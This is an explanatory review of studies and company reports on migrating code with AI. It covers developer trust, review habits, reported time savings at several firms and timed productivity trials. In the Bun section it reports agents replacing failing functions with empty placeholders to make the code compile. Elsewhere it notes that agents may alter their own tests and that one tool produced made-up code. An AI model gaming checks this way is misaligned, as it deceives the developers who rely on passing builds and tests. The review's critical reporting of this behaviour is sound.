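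The researchers had hoped that several drafts would help people find errors, since they could look where the drafts disagreed. But the drafts looked very similar, and some added little. Among the better drafts, the single one that people received had the lowest error rate of its set, so participants with all five had four more to read and none with a lower error rate. Among the worse drafts, the single one had the highest error rate of its set, so a choice could have helped there. For the trie, the five worse drafts ranged from .37 to .60 errors per line. But nobody told participants which drafts had fewer errors, and finding out would have taken a lot of reading.

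Programmers using other tools have had the same trouble. In *HiLDe* (2025), people became frustrated when an assistant offered many similar alternatives, and they struggled to spot meaningful differences between as few as five. Several participants in *Grounded Copilot* disliked the separate window of suggestions, and one asked for a feature to highlight the differences. Some assumed the first suggestion was the best, so they read it closely and skimmed the rest.

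Others in that study liked having a choice, especially when they didn't know how to approach a problem. They took useful lines from several suggestions, or felt more confident when the same function appeared in many of them. That confidence may be misplaced, because one model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Translating a Java program leaves less to explore than solving a new problem, so alternatives are presumably less useful in a migration.

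Choosing between suggestions becomes easier when people can see what each one does. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some participants who could only read the suggestions found them almost identical, while some who saw values as the code ran said this helped them choose. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a lower workload among people whose assistant used tests to discard unsuitable suggestions. The researchers think this was partly because people had fewer suggestions to evaluate.

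In a migration, someone could run the old program and all five drafts on the same inputs and discard any draft whose results differed from the old program's. The IBM participants' editor could run both languages, but they would have had to spend some of their 30 minutes setting up the comparison.

### How good the drafts seemed

Of the 32 participants, 29 (about 91%) rated the quality of the drafts acceptable, good or very good, and three rated it poor or very poor. When asked how useful the drafts were, half answered "a great deal".

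Most participants knew that the drafts were faulty. Seven said the drafts had errors "a great deal", 14 said "somewhat" and nine said "a little". The other two said "not at all", which can't be right, because at least a third of the methods in every draft failed their tests. One participant said the most useful thing about the translation was that it existed. The favourable judgements make sense if people were rating the drafts as a starting point.

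The participants might have been less satisfied if they had seen all the errors. About half described problems with the drafts, and several said the errors were hard to find. One was especially worried about small mistakes in simple statements, such as the missing `- 1`, which are easy to overlook when skimming the code. A person who overlooks such an error will think better of both the draft and their own corrected version.

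The workload ratings are another reason for doubt. The worse drafts had many more errors per line than the better ones, yet Weisz and colleagues found no difference between the two groups on any NASA-TLX dimension. The groups were small, so the test may have missed a difference. But people with the worse drafts also left more errors in their finished code, so they may have felt no extra strain partly because they didn't notice many of the extra errors.

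The errors people did notice could affect their confidence. One participant nearly lost faith in the tool after finding an irrelevant call to a function that handles file paths. Another said the incorrect code made them doubt what they were doing. An absurd line like the file-path call is fairly easy to spot and delete, so it may damage people's trust more than the finished program. A missing `- 1` is more dangerous, but people won't become more careful because of it until they find it.

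## Interviews and observed sessions: how developers judge AI-migrated code

The IBM engineers in the translation experiment valued drafts that most of them knew were faulty. Some of the same researchers had already asked engineers why they might want such code. *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021) reports hour-long interviews with 11 IBM software engineers, none of whom had used an AI that writes code before. The researchers showed them a prototype with a Java function on the left and TransCoder's Python version on the right. The Python contained two genuine mistakes: a loop that produced wrong values and an extra space in an error message.

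M and colleagues gave their 11 developers a much larger change to judge, Amazon Q Code Transformation's upgrade of a whole repository to Java 17. Developers received at random either an upgrade that built successfully or one that failed. Each session lasted 90 minutes, including 20 to 40 minutes for reviewing the changes. All three authors work for Amazon Web Services, which makes the tool, so they had an interest in finding that developers could work with it, though they also report a good deal of failure.

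Interviews and observed sessions are good for learning what developers expect, how they check code and why they accept or reject it. Each study had only 11 participants, too few to show how common these expectations, methods and reasons are. Neither study scored how accurately participants judged the code, so we mostly don't know whether they were right.

### Why correcting the code didn't count as extra work

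The engineers interviewed in 2021 already spent much of their time correcting other people's code. A colleague reviews a change and someone tests it before it goes into a product, and the engineers assumed that an AI's translation would go through the same process. One said he trusted nobody's code until he had tested it. From this point of view, fixing the AI's mistakes isn't extra work, because its first version would be reviewed anyway.

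For the same reason, most didn't think they needed to know how the model worked. One would have been content if the old and new programs gave the same output on five or six test cases.

One engineer would accept any head start, but would rather do the work himself if the translation was "egregiously wrong". Some engineers considered small mistakes trivial to fix, while another expected to get annoyed if he had to keep stopping for errors unrelated to the main problem.

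This reasoning is sound as long as the AI's code takes no longer to review than a colleague's. The engineers had just seen the tool for the first time, on a single function, and were predicting how they would work with it. In the later experiment, engineers who worked with such drafts spent a large part of the session reading them.

### What engineers wanted from marked code

The second version of the prototype marked in red the code that the model was least confident about. Engineers liked this because it showed them where to look first, especially in a large codebase. One described the marks as a checklist, and another wanted to switch each one off after dealing with it.

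The low-confidence marks confused people. The model had flagged brackets, quotation marks and comments, as well as lines that the engineers would have written the same way themselves. Many assumed that the translator followed fixed rules, so they couldn't see why a correct line would get low confidence. One suggested adding a link to explain why the confidence was only 42%.

The third version offered alternative translations for some of the marked passages. These gave people the explanation they had wanted, by showing that low confidence often meant only that Python has several reasonable ways to write the same thing. The alternatives also helped two engineers find the faulty loop, and one of them saw that the alternative was right and the main translation wrong. This result is more encouraging than that of the later experiment with five complete drafts, probably because a few alternatives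 at the uncertain places are much quicker to compare than whole files.

Nobody tested whether the marks made people less careful with the unmarked code. That is the obvious danger of using the marks as a checklist, because a model can assign high confidence to incorrect code.

Developers still want uncertain or risky code marked when agents write the changes. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) ran design workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes to several files at once. The practitioners complained that an agent presents its best and worst code with the same assurance, so they have to check all of it closely. They sketched tools that would mark the risk of each line and file, counting a line as risky if people had rarely changed it. Unlike the red marks of 2021, this measure does not show how uncertain the model was. In a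 migration it might mark far too much code, since old systems contain many files that nobody has touched for years.

Of 43 professionals who watched a demonstration of the resulting design, 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. None had used the tool for real work, and the group was fairly sympathetic to it, since about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops.

### Directing the AI and reviewing its changes

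M and colleagues found that developers wanted to be both directors and reviewers in a migration. They would first tell the AI what they knew about the project and what kind of result they wanted, then check, edit and correct its changes. Participants in the translation experiment had already described the shift towards reviewing, but they could not instruct TransCoder.

Direction matters because developers can disagree about what a good migration is. One participant wanted the smallest change that would get the project building on Java 17. Another wanted the tool to use the functions and optimisations added to Java since version 8. A developer who wants a minimal upgrade may reject good modern code because it adds changes to check and more places for something to break, while one who wants a thorough upgrade may find the minimal version pointless. Both preferences are reasonable, so the AI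 needs to be given the developer's preference in advance and can't resolve the disagreement by writing better code.

Developers who use agents now do a lot of this directing. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All 11 who were building something new wrote the plan themselves, revised the agent's draft, or had the agent polish their own. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. One participant, who was migrating a project between interface component libraries, gave the agent one step at a time, read the changed lines and made corrections by hand.

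Working in small steps makes each review manageable, though it gives up some of the speed of handing over a whole repository.

### The standard of a teammate's code

Developers in the Amazon study said they held the AI's code to the same standard as a human teammate's. They expected it to follow the team's conventions and take account of past decisions. One compared the AI to a junior developer or someone new to the team, who makes mistakes at first and needs guidance but then learns. Developers who expect the AI to learn this way may be disappointed, because a tool doesn't necessarily retain earlier corrections.

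A larger survey suggests that many reviewers are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% would block it if it was written by AI, compared with 19.4% if it was written by a human. Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code, and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

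The two findings are easier to reconcile if "the same standard" refers to the checks people apply. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers kept their usual technical checks but wanted more assurance from them. When a colleague wrote the code, a reviewer can ask why a line is there and knows who will fix it if it breaks. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when AI wrote the change and for 14.6% when a person did.

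Reviewers may still behave differently from how they say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Twenty participants said they used the same criteria with and without the label, but participants looked at labelled code for longer. On one 25-line passage, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%.

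Many also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length. The researchers take this as a sign that they read no more closely. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't count how many each person found, so it's unclear whether the extra seconds were useful.

The difficulty of the code may matter more than who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

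### How trust depends on the result

M and colleagues argue that a migration tool has to earn trust in different ways depending on how its output turned out:

| Output | The risk for the developer | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Spending hours debugging code that was never going to work | Help people recognise quickly that the AI made something up |
| Correct but incomplete | Discarding useful work | Give reasons and links for each change |
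| Correct-looking, with unintended consequences | Introducing a library version with security holes | List the security checks that the code has passed |
| Correct | Spending a long time confirming it | Present the evidence so that people can check it quickly |

In two sessions, developers misjudged the AI's code. One tried to check whether the AI had chosen the right version of a library, and found two articles that recommended different versions. He abandoned the AI's changes and started the upgrade over, but later concluded that the AI's suggestion had been correct, though incomplete. Another developer received code that the AI had made up, and spent the whole session trying to fix the resulting errors. He didn't question the code until the interviewer asked why he was so confident in it.

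Six of the 11 developers gave up on reviewing and started over. That is a lot for a tool meant to save work, although some had deliberately been given a migration that didn't build, and developers working on an unfamiliar project can't ask its team which library version it needs. The recommendations in the table are sensible, but M and colleagues didn't test any of them. Explanations could make matters worse if they are persuasive but wrong.

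### What developers read and what they skip

In more recent studies, researchers have watched developers check an agent's work on real projects. In *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), 19 Microsoft developers used a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. When the agent changed code, the developers nearly always watched it work. They then read the diff (the display of changed lines) in 67% of these cases, and the agent's written explanation in only 31%. For 23% of all prompts, including some that didn't ask for code, their only check was watching the agent.

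A developer who skips a diff may still check the code by reading it later or running it. Participants tested or debugged by hand on 21 of the 33 issues. But most were new to this kind of agent and had a researcher watching, so their everyday habits may well differ.

Developers seem to read more of an agent's code when they know the subject well. Huang and colleagues observed nine developers working with an agent's code in their own field, and all nine reviewed every change. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions, tried out the running program and, in two cases, refused to let the agent install extra packages. If this pattern is general, it is a problem for migrations, where people often know one of the two languages much better than the other, because the least experienced readers would depend most on what they notice when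 they run the program.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with it. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

Some of an agent's work doesn't appear in the code. For example, the agent may ask the developer for permission and then run a command that deletes data. Among the careful reviewers in the survey, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

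### When tests replace reading

Developers can naturally turn to tests instead of reading migrated code. Those in the Amazon study wanted to see test results before they trusted the output, and one pointed out that for all he knew, the tool "could turn off all the tests". The concern was reasonable, since one participant's guide to the AI's work listed the migration as complete when the code compiled and included no step in which the AI ran the tests. Another participant wanted integration and deployment tests as well as unit tests.

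Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed AI code more strictly if it was going to customers than if it was internal or experimental. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Relying on tests this way is reasonable only if they are thorough, which is hard to judge without understanding the code.

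People may not be able to read all the code in a very large change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project where they couldn't realistically do so, so they turned confirmed faults into tests and added lessons to a rulebook for the agents. It also warns that agents may modify their own tests, so someone still has to check the tests.

Reviewers of migrated code may have a lot to find. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code move 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#, with one prompt per feature and no human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, first went through its code by hand and listed 331 business rules and database operations. He then looked for the rules in the new code, ran both versions and compared what they stored.

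On average, the new features matched 70% of the old behaviour. Simple ones reached 92%, but the two most complex reached only 47%. The agent took about five minutes per feature, and preparing the list presumably took Alves far longer. Without the list, he could have read every line the agent wrote and still overlooked a missing rule, because there would have been no code for it.

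## Reports from organisations that migrated code with AI

Several companies have published accounts of migrations in which AI wrote most of the new code. Some of this work had stalled for years and is now finished, so AI can clearly help to complete very large migrations. The amount of time it saved is much less clear, because none of the companies timed a comparable migration without AI, and the savings they report are mostly based on estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand.

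### Widening an identifier at Google

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single kind of migration, the move from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers. Its example is an invented toy shop whose database gives each toy a number, `toy_id`. Changing the declaration of `toy_id` takes seconds, but other code may copy the number into a variable that is too small, or depend on its length. One line reads the number's first bit as bit 31, which has to change to bit 63 once the number has 64 bits. The old line still compiles, so the compiler won't flag it.

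Google's developers had already migrated one identifier by hand, which took about two years. They searched the code for names such as `getToyId`, investigated the results and made the changes. The newer system runs every night and divides the work among conventional tools, an AI model and a developer.

The developer starts by choosing an identifier. The system looks it up in Kythe, an index of Google's code, and collects every place that refers to it, then every place that refers to those, up to five steps away. This produces many lines that need no change, and it can miss places further away. Simple rules then sort the results. For example, a test that uses the number −5 needs a much larger number, while a line that only names a class can stay the same. The developer has to investigate whatever the rules can't sort.

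Next, a version of Gemini that Google had trained on its own code edits the files. It receives a whole file, the numbers of the lines that probably need changing, and a short instruction in English. The system makes three attempts at each file and picks one of the successful ones at random. Some files were too long for the model, and it was weak in Dart because its training data contained too little of the language. Sometimes it only reformatted the code or added comments. Developers could run it again on the same file, but they couldn't predict how many attempts it would take, and they disliked having to make the change by hand in the end.

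Each edited file then has to pass six checks, starting with those that need the least computing. The model must have returned an answer, changed more than the spacing, and produced code that parses. It must also output "yes" when prompted to confirm that the change was necessary. Finally, the code has to build and pass its tests. If any check fails, the system discards the edit and leaves the file to the developer. The checks can also delay correct edits. If a team's tests were already failing for another reason, the developer had to persuade that team to fix them first.

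The developer reads and corrects every change that passes, then sends it to the code's owners, who decide whether to accept it. The 39 migrations in the study involved 306 reviewers from 149 teams. Two of the identifiers affected so many systems that the changes had to go live gradually while people watched for problems. The AI system did not help with the rollout or the monitoring.

### Who wrote the changes

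Three developers carried out the 39 migrations over twelve months, in 595 changes:

| Who wrote the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
| A developer alone | 152 | 25.55% |

Ziftci and colleagues add the first two rows and report that the model generated 74.45% of the changes. This is accurate, but developers had to edit just over half of those changes. Nikolov and colleagues, who describe the same work, write that in most cases the engineer had to undo at least some of the model's work because it was wrong or unnecessary.

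The model also made 69.46% of the 93,574 edits. Each edit is a single character added, deleted or replaced, so a year's work by three developers and a model comes to about 40 pages of text. That is too little for typing to have made these migrations slow.

Counting characters also includes the model's mistakes in its share of the edits. The researchers compared the original file with the model's version, and then the model's version with the final one. If the model adds a 20-character comment and a developer deletes it, each is counted as making 20 edits, although the final file is identical to the original.

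### How Google arrived at a 50% saving

The three developers estimated that the system had halved the total time a migration took, compared with their earlier attempts. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tracked the hours, and that the developers had given feedback on the system while it was being built, which may have biased them in its favour.

The comparison with earlier attempts also reflects changes other than the AI model. In those attempts, developers used simple text searches and started the tests themselves. The new system found the relevant code more accurately and ran the tests automatically. Developers valued the better search even for changes they wrote by hand. Google would presumably have achieved some of the saving without the model.

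Nikolov and colleagues write that the 50% estimate includes the time needed to review the changes and put them into use. But the estimate came from the engineers doing the migration, who could see when a review came back but could hardly have known how long 306 other people spent reading. If the AI's changes took longer to review than a colleague's, the estimate could easily have left out the extra time.

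Ziftci and colleagues point out that the estimate is roughly in line with the model's share of the changes and edits. This is weak support, because the total saving depends on how long each step used to take:

$$\text{total saving} = \sum_i f_i s_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the original time spent on step $i$, and $s_i$ is the fraction of that time the new system saves. If writing the edits had taken 30% of the original time and the model saved 70% of that, this step would contribute 21 percentage points to the total saving, and the other 29 would have to come from finding, checking and reviewing the code.

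The 50% is also the minimum saving Google had set as its standard of success. Nikolov and colleagues define that standard in one place as saving at least half the time and in another as making the work at least 50% faster. A team that completes 15 tasks a month instead of 10 is 50% faster, but it saves only a third of the time on each task.

They also write that the whole job would have taken hundreds of engineering years by hand, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of half. Three developers working for a year contribute at most three engineering years, so a saving of half implies at most six by hand. The reviewers' time would increase the total, and the 39 identifiers may be only part of the job, but these two factors would have to account for nearly all of the hundreds of years.

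The reports on Google's other migrations have similar gaps. In three months, engineers moved 5,359 test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, a newer version of the testing framework, and committed about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. Reviewers were the bottleneck, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week. For a migration away from Joda, a date-and-time library, technical leads estimated a saving of about 89% by comparing the AI tool with their experience of migrating manually. That estimate covers only small groups of connected files. Larger groups, which are harder to change safely, were still causing difficulties.

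*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) repeats the 50% estimate. Three papers now report this one estimate, which apparently comes from the same few developers.

### What an agent left out in Belo Horizonte

Google's migrations left most of the code unchanged. An agent that rewrites an old program in a new language has many more chances to leave something out. When Alves and colleagues had Claude Code migrate features of a shopping mall system from Visual Basic 6, it reproduced only 231 of the 331 rules and database operations, at a total cost of $50.29.

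Of the 100 that it got wrong, 94 were missing and only six were present but incorrect:

| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| A neighbouring function was missing, such as data import or reports | 42 |
| A database operation was missing | 22 |
| A business rule was missing | 20 |
| A connection to another module was missing | 10 |
| The code was there but wrong | 6 |

In the IBM experiment, AI drafts greatly reduced omissions, but the researchers gave the model one method at a time, so it had little opportunity to skip any. Claude Code had to work out what belonged to a feature. It had all the relevant old code but focused on the main function and missed much of what surrounded it.

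Some of these omissions would matter a great deal to a business. The old system could hold a large purchase request until the right people approved it, and it emailed them to ask for approval. The new version saved the request but contacted no one. Another feature checked whether a record already existed before saving it, but the new version left out the check and created duplicates.

The agent reproduced 85% of the business rules in features of medium complexity and 83% in the simplest ones, so size alone didn't determine how well it did. In the features that went well, programmers had kept the rules together in the main classes. The agent tended to miss rules scattered among the screens where users enter data, such as a filter that hid invalid brands from a list. A list of such rules would probably help the agent, but somebody who knows the old system would have to write it.

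Alves and colleagues consider the balance of cost and benefit favourable, at an average of $0.15 per rule or operation, or about $0.22 if the ones the agent got wrong are excluded. Either amount is tiny compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but an engineer still has to find and repair the 100 failures. The researchers didn't repair them or time anyone migrating the same features by hand, so their figures can't show how much labour the agent would save. They expect repeated rounds with human feedback to produce better results.

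### The same migration at Airbnb and Asana

Airbnb and Asana moved their tests from Enzyme to React Testing Library. Both tools test components, the parts that make up a web page. Enzyme's tests examine a component's internal workings, whereas React Testing Library's tests check what appears on the page, so programmers have to rethink many tests as well as replace the old commands.

*Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, by Covey-Brandt, describes how Airbnb rewrote nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks. For each file, the system rewrote the test, ran it, and fixed style and data type errors. Whenever a check failed, the model received the error message and the latest version of the file and tried again. The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then spent four days studying typical failures and improving the instructions, which brought the total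 to 97%. By then the system had tried many of the remaining files 50 to 100 times. Engineers finished the remaining files, just under 100, by hand in another week, working from the AI's failed versions.

The four hours exclude the time engineers spent building the system. A team at an internal hackathon had also shown in 2023 that the approach could work. The fairer comparison is between the six weeks and Airbnb's original estimate of a year and a half of engineering time.

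By 2026, an agent needed much less setup. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes running up to four copies of OpenAI's Codex, each in a different part of the codebase, with a five-sentence prompt. More elaborate arrangements mostly made the results worse. Engineers intervened most often because Asana's own checking tools were slow and unreliable. Some internal documents still recommended Enzyme, which misled the agents. The migration took a week and a half of engineering time over two weeks and cost about $12,000 for models and computing.

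OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) compares Asana's two-week migration with an estimate of five years and $6 million. Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, explained both numbers in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering. The five years were how long the migration would have taken as a low-priority project that people worked on occasionally, not five years of continuous work. The headline therefore compares a project that people had largely set aside with one that had somebody's full attention.

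To calculate the $6 million, Ubilla's team made a generous estimate of how long one file would take by hand, multiplied it by the number of files and an hourly rate, and added time for removing the old framework. Asana's *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt*, another version of the company's post, instead multiplies the salaries of three full-time engineers by five years. It is unlikely that both calculations really led to $6 million.

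Airbnb's estimate for the same kind of work shows how uncertain such baselines are. The figures below assume that an engineer works 2,000 hours a year and costs $400,000, the middle of the range in Asana's calculation:

| | Airbnb | Asana |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Nearly 3,500 | Over 3,000 |
| Estimated work by hand | 1.5 engineering years | About 15 engineering years |
| Estimated time per file by hand | About 50 minutes | About 10 hours |

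Asana's files may have been harder, since it had already migrated about a quarter of its tests, partly choosing easy ones. Its estimate also includes improving the tests and removing old code. But these factors hardly seem enough to explain the twelvefold difference between the two companies' estimates. Asana worked about 500 times as fast with AI by its own estimate of the time per file, and about 40 times as fast by Airbnb's. Either speedup would be extraordinary, but its size depends more on the choice of baseline than on anything that happened during the migration.

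The $12,000 also leaves out the engineers' pay. At the same salary, a week and a half of their time costs about another $12,000, which is still very little compared with a realistic cost of doing the work by hand.

It's harder to tell how carefully people checked the result. According to OpenAI, an engineer looked at the agents' progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change. One engineer doing nothing but reviewing for a week and a half, or about 60 working hours, would have had at most 72 seconds per file. Either the reviews were very quick, or other people did some of them and their hours aren't in the total.

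Checking matters more than usual here because the migrated code consists of tests, and a rewritten test can pass because it no longer checks much. Airbnb reports that it preserved the tests' original intent and their coverage, which is the share of the program's code that runs during testing. Coverage doesn't show whether a test would detect a wrong result. A better check would be to add deliberate faults to the program and see whether the old and new tests detect the same ones, but neither company reports doing this.

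### What was left for people to do in the Bun translation

The translation of Bun into Rust was a much bigger risk, because it replaced the program itself. Sumner reports that agents wrote all the code. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

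For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output. When something went wrong, he generally corrected their instructions and let them redo the work instead of repairing the code himself. Early on, agents working in the same folder ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders.

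At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. These reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but nobody could read a million new lines closely in that time. He mainly checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions. The existing tests are especially important because the same kind of model wrote and reviewed the code and might overlook the same mistakes.

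The agents' work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge, when Sumner was not yet confident enough to release the new version. Afterwards the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review, and continuous testing with generated inputs led to about 15 further fixes. Almost two months after the merge, most users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

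Claude Code had been using the Rust translation since June, however, and Willison (2026) confirmed this from outside the company by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. This is good evidence that the translation works in practice. Sumner's comparison of one engineer working for 11 days with three engineers working for a year is less convincing, because it omits the work done after the merge.

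### Finished changes that nobody accepted

A central team can generate changes faster than other teams can deal with them. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, show how often this happened, because they also counted the changes that went nowhere. Bloomberg used AI to propose 2,333 migrations to the teams that owned the code. One group moved C++ projects to a new build system, and the other changed how the company packages Python programs. At least two months after each proposal, the outcomes were:

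| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

The researchers attribute much of the difference to testing. Before proposing a C++ change, the system built the project and ran its tests, so reviewers received code that already worked. A Python program could pass the system's basic checks and still fail in use, so the team that accepted it took on the risk. This explanation is plausible, but the C++ work also started earlier, involved more uniform projects and had a part-time engineer to help with reviews.

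Most of the unaccepted changes may have been good. The migrations had no deadline, and the owners had to review and deploy the changes for benefits they would notice later, if at all. Even rejected changes were sometimes useful. Owners rejected a Python change in 51 repositories. They later completed the migration themselves in 34 of these, reusing most of the AI's work in 14.

Corchero and colleagues estimate that the accepted changes represent well over a thousand days of manual work. They assume about two days for each C++ migration and one or two for each Python migration, and these assumptions come from the team that built the system. They don't subtract the time owners spent reviewing changes or the time spent building the system. The total is therefore better read as a rough measure of the work completed than as time saved, especially since much of this work would otherwise have stayed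 in a backlog.

### Which migrations get written about

Bloomberg reported more than its 729 completed migrations, whereas most other company accounts cover only successes. Companies have good reasons to publish successes, and much less reason to write about agents that spent a month producing unusable code. Airbnb's article ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, Asana wrote its post as part of a partnership with OpenAI, and Sumner works for the company whose model he used.

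This bias makes the published projects a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, or how much time an average one saves. For example, Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari describe how Salesforce rewrote 57,000 tests in nine months instead of an estimated six years, but we don't know how many similar projects other companies abandoned. The bias casts little doubt on whether the migrations took place, since Asana has removed Enzyme and people are using the Rust version of Bun.

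Reports of successful projects occasionally include failures. In *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale*, Mishra and Vejju (2026) write that Uber's attempt to migrate several test files at once with generative AI "was unsuccessful". Uber instead used OpenRewrite, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules, and kept AI for investigating failed builds and tests. In four months, Uber migrated over 75,000 test classes and changed 1.25 million lines. Yet Gergely lists this project among the successes of AI-assisted migration and credits it to two engineers and AI.

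Most of these accounts compare AI with programmers making every change by hand, but Uber's project suggests that for a repetitive migration the realistic alternative may be a good set of rules. Google judged that rules alone couldn't handle its JUnit migration because there were too many unusual cases. Uber was moving between different versions, could build on rules that others had already written, and skipped the files its rules couldn't handle. AI may save a great deal of time compared with manual work but much less compared with a rule-based tool.

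A company with enough similar projects could measure the time saved with a randomised experiment. Bloomberg, for instance, could have chosen at random which C++ projects received an AI-written change and which were migrated without AI, and had everyone involved, including reviewers, record their hours. Corchero and colleagues considered a narrower experiment on whether data from running programs improved the AI's migrations, but decided against it because of the cost and because it would have involved live products. Similar objections probably explain why companies rely on estimates. However, timed trials of other programming work show that programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

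## Timed trials: how fast programmers were and how fast they thought they were

Programmers liked AI assistants before studies had shown that the assistants saved them time. In an early experiment by Xu and colleagues, participants' opinions were mostly positive, but measurements of their work were inconclusive. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Vaithilingam and colleagues. GitHub Copilot didn't necessarily make participants in that study faster or help them finish more tasks, but they preferred working with it because it gave them a good starting point.

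People can like a tool without believing it saves time, so neither result shows that they misjudged their speed. Two well-known trials timed the work and also asked participants how much time they thought AI had saved. Participants in one trial overestimated the time saved, and those in the other underestimated it.

### Google's trial of 2024

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task in C++. Half of them, chosen at random, used three AI features in Google's code editor, and the other half switched them off. The features completed code as engineers typed, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and edited code according to instructions in English. The engineers had to turn an existing change of ten files into a service that logs messages from a made-up product, and they were done when all the tests passed.

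Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a 16% difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .038). The researchers also analysed the logarithms of the times so that a few very long sessions would not dominate the result. In that analysis, after adjusting for how well engineers knew C++ and this kind of logging, AI reduced the time by about 26%.

But the two halves also differed by chance in how much they normally programmed. Of the engineers with AI, 44% programmed for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the others, and engineers who programmed that much were about 32% faster at the task with or without AI. When the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, such as seniority, the estimated time saving fell to 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% less time to 3% more. A saving of about a fifth is plausible, but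 the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

Google was testing its own tools, though it would have had trouble finding outsiders who could use them. The engineers were also working on code they had never seen before, where an assistant probably helps more than it would on a program they had helped write.

### Sixteen developers and 246 of their own tasks

METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, recruited 16 developers who knew their code extremely well for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average and contributed about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

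Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their own hours, including time spent on corrections reviewers asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

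Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip was a real improvement on trials that count lines of code or finished changes. With AI, people may write longer code or split one change into three, and both would look like extra output. Here the researchers compared the time for work that developers had already defined:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

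A negative *S* means that AI saved time. Developers forecast an *S* of −24%, and at the end of the study they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these averages would mean:

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Actual time without AI | 100 |
| Forecast time with AI | 76 |
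| Actual time with AI | 119 |
| Time the developer later thinks it would have taken without AI | 149 |

The last row follows from the developers' estimate of a 20% saving, since 119 is 80% of 149. On these figures, the task takes the developer 19 minutes longer with AI, but the developer believes AI saved 30 minutes. No individual made exactly this mistake, because developers gave one estimate for the whole study instead of one per task.

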